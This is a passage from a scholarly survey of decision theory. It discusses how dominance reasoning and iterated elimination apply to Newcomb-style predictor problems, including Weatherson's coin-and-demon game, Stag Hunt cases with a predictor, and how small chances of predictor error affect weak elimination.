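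To delete pC, the chooser must now be certain both that the forecast is not C and that it would not have been C if she had done B. In a game, the corresponding condition is that each player believes the others would still be rational if she changed her strategy, believes that they would hold the same belief about everyone else, and so on. Halpern and Pass proved that the strategies compatible with this condition are exactly those that survive repeated removal of minimax dominated strategies.

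Ghislain Fourny makes the stronger assumption that players predict one another perfectly and would have done so whatever anyone had chosen. His procedure removes outcomes instead of whole strategies. In each round, a player works out the most she can guarantee herself among the remaining outcomes, and the procedure removes every outcome that gives her less. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting. The first round removes the two outcomes in which only one player defects, because each gives somebody 0. Mutual cooperation is then the only remaining outcome in which a player cooperates, so she can guarantee 3 by cooperating. The second round therefore removes mutual defection, and both players cooperate. For a single chooser whose predictor could not have been wrong, the only possible outcomes in the 6-4-0 table are 6, 2 and 8, so the same assumption leads her to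 C.

Spohn's *dependency equilibria* allow the players' acts to be correlated without requiring perfect prediction. Such an equilibrium assigns probabilities to the combinations of acts so that every act with a positive probability has the highest expected payoff *given that the player does it*. If an act has probability zero, Spohn gives it a small probability and lets that shrink toward zero. Suppose both prisoners are certain to cooperate, and each would almost certainly defect if the other did. Cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting about 1, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Mutual defection is also one, for players whose acts are independent. Spohn had earlier given causal decision theorists their main argument against self-prediction, but Spencer and Wells report that by 2012 he was arguing that even the causal rule recommends taking one box.

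## Dominated acts when the predictor is treated as a player, 2010 to 2026

In a game, another player chooses the column and has a reason for the choice. We can read a table of forecasts the same way if we give the predictor a payoff of 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. Here is the 6-4-0 table in that form, with the chooser's payoff first in each cell.

| | pA | pB | pC |
|---|---|---|---|
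| A | 6, 1 | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B | 4, 0 | 2, 1 | 9, 0 |
| C | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 8, 1 |

B dominates C as before. Once C is gone, pC earns the predictor nothing, while tossing a coin between pA and pB earns it an average of ½ against either remaining act. This mixture strongly dominates pC, so ordinary elimination removes that column. The same happens in any table, because forecasting a removed act never earns the predictor anything, and guessing at random among the remaining acts sometimes does. In this game, paired elimination by strong dominance is therefore the same as ordinary strong elimination. The chooser can delete pC without having an opinion about her own act if she thinks the predictor wants to be right and takes her to be rational.

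A and pA form a Nash equilibrium exactly when no act has a higher payoff than A in pA, since the predictor cannot improve on a correct forecast. With an infallible predictor, A is ratifiable under the same condition.

### Which game the predictor is playing

Wallace (2010), in *Diachronic Rationality and Prediction-Based Games*, examined the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory using simple games in which agents predict one another's acts. He focused mainly on the requirement that a rational agent act consistently over time, and applied it to then-recent work by Egan, who devised the Psychopath Button.

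Plommer (2015) reports in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that Wallace and Frank Arntzenius both tried to defend a form of causal decision theory against Egan's cases by describing deliberation that ends in a "mixed" decision. In the Psychopath Button, the chooser could end up 10% confident that she was a psychopath, which would make pressing and refraining equally good. The counterpart in a game is an equilibrium in which a player randomises. Plommer objects that in many of these cases the proposal relies on calculating expected utilities incorrectly. He tentatively prefers Joyce's alternative, which leads to a similar process of deliberation.

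Borrowing mixed equilibria from game theory raises a further difficulty. Randomising protects a player because her opponent cannot foresee the result, but a good enough predictor might. Schwarz raised this objection to staying undecided in Death in Damascus, and Nash's existence theorem does not cover an opponent who can foresee the result.

The 6-4-0 payoffs also fit a game in which the chooser moves first and the predictor sees her act before naming it. She should then choose C, which is the evidential answer. A causal decision theorist will object that this is the wrong game, because the real forecast does not respond to the chooser's act. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, keeps the players' choices simultaneous but assumes that each player would have anticipated differently had the other decided differently. In games without ties or randomising, his solution is unique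 whenever it exists, and no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Equilibria of the game with a fixed forecast need not have either property.

### Coins and signals

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game of this kind in which one round of elimination leaves two acts. A fair coin lands, and the chooser sees the result but a demon does not. She announces "Up" or "Down", and the demon then guesses how the coin landed. The demon gets 1 if it is right and nothing otherwise. These are her payoffs:

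| Coin | Her act | Demon guesses Heads | Demon guesses Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Before the game starts, the demon forecasts her whole strategy: what she would do after Heads and after Tails. It is almost always right. Her choice doesn't influence this forecast, but it can influence the demon's guess. If the demon expects the same act after both results, it learns nothing from her announcement and tosses its own coin to decide what to guess. It does the same if her act surprises it.

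After Heads, Up pays at least 40 and Down pays nothing. Evidential and causal decision theorists agree on Up here, because its worst payoff is above the best payoff from Down. Weatherson takes this to be so clear that the demon will foresee it. In the terms used here, we remove the two strategies that involve Down after Heads, together with the forecasts of them. The two remaining forecasts differ only about Tails. If the coin does land Tails, she can expect the following:

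| | Demon foresaw Up | Demon foresaw Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

If the demon foresaw Up after both Heads and Tails, it will toss its coin whatever she does now. Up then pays her an average of 34 (from 40 and 28), and Down an average of 22 (from 0 and 44). If the demon foresaw Up after Heads but Down after Tails, it will guess Heads when it hears "Up", which pays her 40, and Tails when it hears "Down", which pays her 44.

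Up would have paid more than Down under both deleted forecasts. It would have paid 28 against Down's nothing if the demon expected Down after Heads and Up after Tails, and 34 against Down's 22 if the demon expected Down after both. Up is better by 12 in one remaining column and worse by 4 in the other, so neither act dominates and elimination stops. Both acts are ratifiable if the demon is accurate. The causal rule favours Down if she is more than 75% confident that the demon predicted Down, and Up if she is less confident.

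An evidential decision theorist chooses Down after Tails because 44 is more than 34. She gets 40 after Heads and 44 after Tails, an average of 42. Gallow's theory compares the margins, 12 against 4, and recommends Up. The demon foresees that too, so the announcement of a chooser who follows Gallow's theory reveals nothing, and all four outcomes of playing Up are equally likely. Her average is 127. After Tails she gets 34 instead of 44, but after Heads she can expect 220 instead of 40.

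Weatherson uses the coin game against the argument that one-boxers must be right about Newcomb's problem because they end up richer. In this game, followers of evidential theory end up poorer than followers of Gallow's theory, but he does not conclude that Gallow's theory is better, because the result depends on the 400 payoff. If we replace the 400 with a smaller positive number x, neither theory changes its advice, but the average for Gallow's theory becomes (108 + x)/4, which is below evidential theory's 42 when x is below 60. So which theory makes people richer depends on a payoff that is irrelevant to the only choice on which they disagree. He allows that theories that assess acts by something other than their consequences may still be able to use the argument.

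Ian Wells had already published a case against the same argument in 2019, in which an evidential decision theorist pays to restrict her options in a later choice. Ahmed replied that the comparison was unfair because the evidential and causal choosers had different evidence about what they would later do. Weatherson doubts that this helps, since one-boxers and two-boxers also expect different things to be in the opaque box. He adds that in his game every chooser who sees Tails believes that she would have played Up after Heads and that the demon foresaw this. That is true, though the choosers still have different beliefs about what the demon foresaw for Tails.

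The demon forecasts conduct that may never take place, which is common in games but did not arise in the earlier tables. The chooser's payoff after Heads depends on what she *would have* done after Tails. Bargaining can work the same way. Suppose one person proposes how to split some money and another can reject it, leaving both with nothing. If the proposer foresees that she would reject a small share, he offers a larger one, so she never has to reject anything. If he misreads her and offers a small share anyway, rejecting it costs her money. Someone who judges only that act will not approve of the rejection, though someone who judges whole plans may.

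### Two ratifiable acts

The table that remains after Tails has the structure of a Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters catch a stag if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Here is an invented version with a predictor:

| | Foresaw stag | Foresaw hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 10 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 7 | 7 |

Each act is best if it is the one predicted. Weatherson finds four views about such cases among philosophers who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Arntzenius and Gustafsson compare the payoffs of each act when the prediction is right, and so favour stag, since 10 is more than 7. Wedgwood, Gallow, Podgorski and David Barnett in effect compare the row totals, 10 for stag and 14 for hare, and favour hare. For Joyce, the answer depends on how likely the chooser thinks each act is when she starts to deliberate. Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco hold that either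 act is permissible.

In *Indecisive Decision Theory*, a talk from October 2021, Weatherson argued that the correct theory should permit both ratifiable acts in predictor problems like the Stag Hunt, but should not call them tied. He held that no theory can systematically pick one of the two without violating basic principles of dynamic coherence, which concern how a person's choices at different times should fit together. If the acts were tied, an extra cent for hunting stag would make hunting hare wrong. On Weatherson's view, a small bonus need not have that effect, and hunting hare would still be the better act if the predictor had foreseen it.

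His own numbers from the coin game show how a rule that picks a winner can run into problems. Suppose the chooser compares her two remaining plans before the coin lands. "Always Up" means choosing Up however the coin lands, and "Signal" means choosing Up after Heads and Down after Tails.

| | Foresaw Always Up | Foresaw Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Always Up | 127 | 40 |
| Signal | 121 | 42 |

A rule that compares the payoffs from correct forecasts selects Always Up, by 127 to 42. But if the coin lands Tails, the same rule selects Down, by 44 to 34, so following it would require her to abandon the original plan, even though she knew from the start that Tails was possible and what the payoff table would then be.

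Comparing row totals gives consistent advice here, because it favours Always Up in advance and Up after Tails. The method works less well for another invented table, where all three acts are ratifiable.

| | pA | pB | pC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 10 |

When she chooses between two acts and counts only the forecasts of those two, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, by 18 to 10 each time. If she is offered A first, and must choose between B and C if she declines, she knows she would choose B, so she takes A. If she is offered B first, she knows she would later choose C over A, so she takes B. What she gets therefore depends on the order of the offers, even though the acts, forecasts and payoffs are the same.

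A theory that permits every ratifiable act avoids both conflicts. It permits both plans before the coin lands and both acts after Tails, and it permits all three acts in the last table whatever the order of the questions. Its drawback is that in the Nice Demon it permits the act that brings 1 as well as Weirich's choice, which brings 2. A defender can reply that if the chooser takes the 1, the demon had foreseen it and the other act would have given her nothing, so she did not turn down anything better. I think this is a good answer for somebody who already accepts two-boxing, but it will not persuade anybody else, because it is the same reply two-boxers give to the complaint about the missing million.

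### Weak dominance and the order of removal

When the predictor is infallible, weak elimination can remove a ratifiable act but strong elimination cannot, so none of these disputes affects strong elimination. In the invented table below, A weakly dominates both other acts.

| | pA | pB | pC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If we remove B and pB first, A and C yield 1 in both remaining columns, and we have no reason to remove C. If we remove C and pC first, A and B survive for the same reason. If we remove B and C at once, only A is left. So we can't tell from the table alone which acts survive.

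The error is to ignore what a chooser would know if she chose B. With an infallible predictor, she would know that it had foreseen B. She would get 1, and A would also have given her 1. B is worse than A only in pC, and she could be in pC only if the predictor had predicted that she would choose C. All three acts are ratifiable, and if mistakes are impossible she has no reason to prefer one to another.

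An act is *dominated at home* if some alternative is at least as good in every remaining column and better in the act's own prediction state. It is *dominated only away* if it is weakly dominated but no act that dominates it does better in that state. B and C are dominated only away. Any strongly dominated act is dominated at home.

Even if the predictor never makes a mistake, a chooser who knows what she is choosing has a reason to reject an act that is worse than some alternative when the predictor has predicted it. If she chose it, she would know that a particular alternative would have been better. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz calls the principle behind this "Could-Have-Done-Better", which says that one should not choose an act that one knows would leave one worse off than some identifiable alternative. The simplest argument for taking both boxes relies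 on the same principle. Ahmed argues that whatever supports it also supports a similar principle for sequences of choices, which causal decision theory appears to violate. This is a challenge for causal theorists who rely on the first principle, but it does not show that either principle is false.

Suppose act B dominates act A, but does strictly better than A only when the predictor has not predicted A. A may still fail the ratifiability test if some third act does better than A when A is predicted. But B's dominance is no objection to A unless the predictor might be wrong.

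### Removing only what is dominated at home

Here is another invented table, in which no act is strongly dominated.

| | pA | pB | pC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

B ties with C in pA and pB and yields 1 more in pC, so C is dominated at home. After we remove C and pC, A ties with B in pA and yields 1 more in pB, so B is also dominated at home. Removing B leaves only A.

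With an infallible predictor, a self-aware chooser can follow both steps, but she needs more than she did for strong dominance. If she gives pC no weight, B and C have the same causal expected utility, so rationality alone would allow her to choose C. But she would know she was choosing C, so she would be certain of pC and see that B has the higher causal expected utility. To be certain that she will not do C, she therefore needs every part of the definition of a self-aware chooser, including awareness of her choice.

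If we remove only acts that are dominated at home, the order makes no difference to the result. The proof resembles the one for strong dominance in games:

1. Suppose D dominates X at home. As long as X is in the table, so is pX, because paired elimination deletes that column only along with X. So if D is still there, it still dominates X at home, however many other columns have gone.
2. If we have removed D, some act E was at least as good as D in every column that was left at the time. One of those columns was pX, so E is better than X in pX, and it is at least as good as X in the others.
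3. If E has gone as well, we replace it in the same way until we reach an act that is still there. X can therefore still be removed.
4. As with strong dominance, two sequences carried to the end must then agree. If the second kept an act that the first removed, the earliest such act would still be dominated at home in the second's final table.

(If several acts go in one round, they cannot all have been dominated only by one another in a circle, because each dominator is strictly better somewhere, so a replacement always survives the round.)

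In the table of ones and zeros, this argument fails at the first step because B is worse than A only in pC, which we can delete while B is still in the table. Removing only acts that are dominated at home also keeps every ratifiable act when the predictor is infallible, since each removed act was worse than some other act in its own prediction state.

### What a small chance of error changes

The restricted procedure leaves all three acts in the table of ones and zeros, and many people will feel that she should choose A, which can't do worse than the others and might do better. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow discusses a principle that supports this choice. Suppose that her choice has no influence on whether an event happens, and that two acts are equally rational on the supposition that it doesn't happen. According to the principle, the two acts then rank as they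 do on the supposition that it happens. A and B tie if the predictor didn't foresee C, and A is better if it did, so A ranks above B. The same reasoning, applied to whether the predictor foresaw B, ranks A above C. Gallow notes that orthodox causal decision theory satisfies the principle, but he argues that the principle leads to instability when combined with minimal assumptions.

The causal rule supports the ranking only if the event has some probability. The difference between A and B in expected utility is exactly the probability of pC, so if that is zero, they tie. But suppose she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the predictor would mistake a person who chooses B for one who chooses C. B is then worth 0.999 and A is worth 1 if she chooses B. However small the chance, it is enough to reject B, because B has no compensating advantage. (A lexicographic probability system has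 the same effect by using pC to break the tie.)

This also explains the trouble with the order of removal. If any mistake is possible, A is better than both B and C, and rejecting B does not change that, because the predictor may still have foreseen B by mistake and pB still has a small probability. The objection to C disappears only if we treat pB as impossible. A chooser could consistently reject B and keep C, but she would have to think that the predictor sometimes mistakes B-choosers for C-choosers but never the reverse, which nothing in the payoffs suggests.

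So if every mistake has some probability, she can remove all the weakly dominated acts in one round. It is tempting to carry on in the same way, but the second table shows why she can't. C goes in the first round because B is better than C in pC and equal elsewhere. A weakly dominates B in what is left. Now suppose that she chooses A, and let β be the probability that the predictor has mistaken her for a B-chooser and γ the probability that it has mistaken her for a C-chooser. A pays 1 more than B in the first case and 2 less in the second, and they tie if the forecast is right. Hence

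U(A given A) − U(B given A) = β − 2γ,

and A is better only if β is more than twice γ. The probability of a mistake may be as small as we like. It is the ratio that matters, because the two acts tie in pA, where nearly all the weight is.

Suppose the predictor is right 98% of the time and makes each possible mistake 1% of the time. If she chooses A, A is worth 0.99 to her and B would be worth 1.00. If she chooses B, B is worth only 0.03 and A would be worth 0.99. She would regret either choice, but B far more. No one in this position can be a self-aware chooser, for the same reason as in Death in Damascus. A rational chooser who does not know which act she will choose can settle on a probability of about 1% for B, which makes A and B equally good.

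In practice, she will almost certainly choose A, and she loses at most a hundredth of a unit by doing so. But she can't eliminate B on the ground that she is rational, since a rational person could choose it. If she is sure she will choose A, she should think B is slightly better.

A strong second round does not have this weakness. If A's payoff in pA were 1.1 instead of 1, A would beat B by at least 0.1 in both remaining columns. By the formula g/(g + l), this gain would outweigh a possible loss of 2 as long as the probability of pC was below 0.1/2.1, about 4.8%. She would not need to know how the remaining probability was divided between pA and pB, or which mistakes were more common.

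Small errors that she cannot rank therefore justify one round of weak elimination followed by rounds of strong elimination, as in the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure for games. This leaves A in the table of ones and zeros, and A and B in the second table. Removing acts that are dominated at home instead leaves all three acts in the table of ones and zeros, and only A in the second. When acts tie, then, replacing a predictor that cannot err with one that very rarely does gives her reasons to reject some acts that she had no reason to reject before, and she may no longer be sure that the last remaining act is best.

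### Whether the predictor's mistakes can be ranked

To continue with weak elimination, she needs reason to think that some mistakes are much more likely than others, and that their likelihoods fall in the right order. In the second table, she needs the predictor to mistake A-choosers for B-choosers more than twice as often as for C-choosers.

A good predictor's record gives her few mistakes from which to estimate the ratio. A predictor that errs once in a thousand forecasts will have made about ten mistakes in ten thousand. If seven of those mistook an A-chooser for a B-chooser and three mistook an A-chooser for a C-chooser, the ratio is just over two. But if the two mistakes were equally likely, a split at least that favourable would occur about one time in six. The ratio she needs also depends on the payoffs. If B's payoff in pC were 200 instead of 2, the favourable mistake would have to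 be more than 200 times as common as the other.

The chooser might know how the predictor works. If it watches which of several boxes a person glances at, it will tend to confuse adjacent boxes, which could make its errors very lopsided. But a box's position has nothing to do with the round in which its act was eliminated, so the errors may be lopsided in the wrong direction. If the boxes stand in the order A, C, B, for example, the predictor will tend to mistake A-choosers for C-choosers, which favours B.

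A predictor that works by thinking about her reasons is more promising. To expect C, it has to think that she will choose an act that B weakly dominates. To expect B, it need only think that she will reject C and fail to take the next step. If she is confident that the predictor is much more likely to make the second mistake than the first, she has the ranking she needs. Brandenburger and colleagues' players do something similar when they treat every rational strategy of an opponent as infinitely more likely than any irrational one. But she can't get this substantial belief about the predictor by introspection. It also has to hold at every round, so in a longer table the predictor must be much more likely to expect her to stop after three steps than after two, and after two than after one.

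Treating the predictor as a player gives one more argument for A. In 1978 the economist Roger Myerson suggested that players in a game make worse mistakes far less often than milder ones. Suppose that the chooser and the predictor both occasionally make mistakes in this pattern, and that the predictor is rewarded only for being right. C is always a worse mistake for the chooser than B, because it yields less in pC and the same elsewhere, so she chooses B by mistake much more often than C. The predictor then does better by forecasting B than by forecasting C, so it forecasts C by mistake far less often than B. This makes β much larger than γ, and A is best.

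The argument derives the ranking from the payoffs instead of assuming it. But it applies only to a predictor that makes mistakes less often when they would reduce its payoff more, and we have no reason to expect that of a brain scanner. The chooser must also think that she sometimes does C by accident. If she is certain that she will do A, forecasts of B and C are equally useless to the predictor, so its payoffs no longer rank them.
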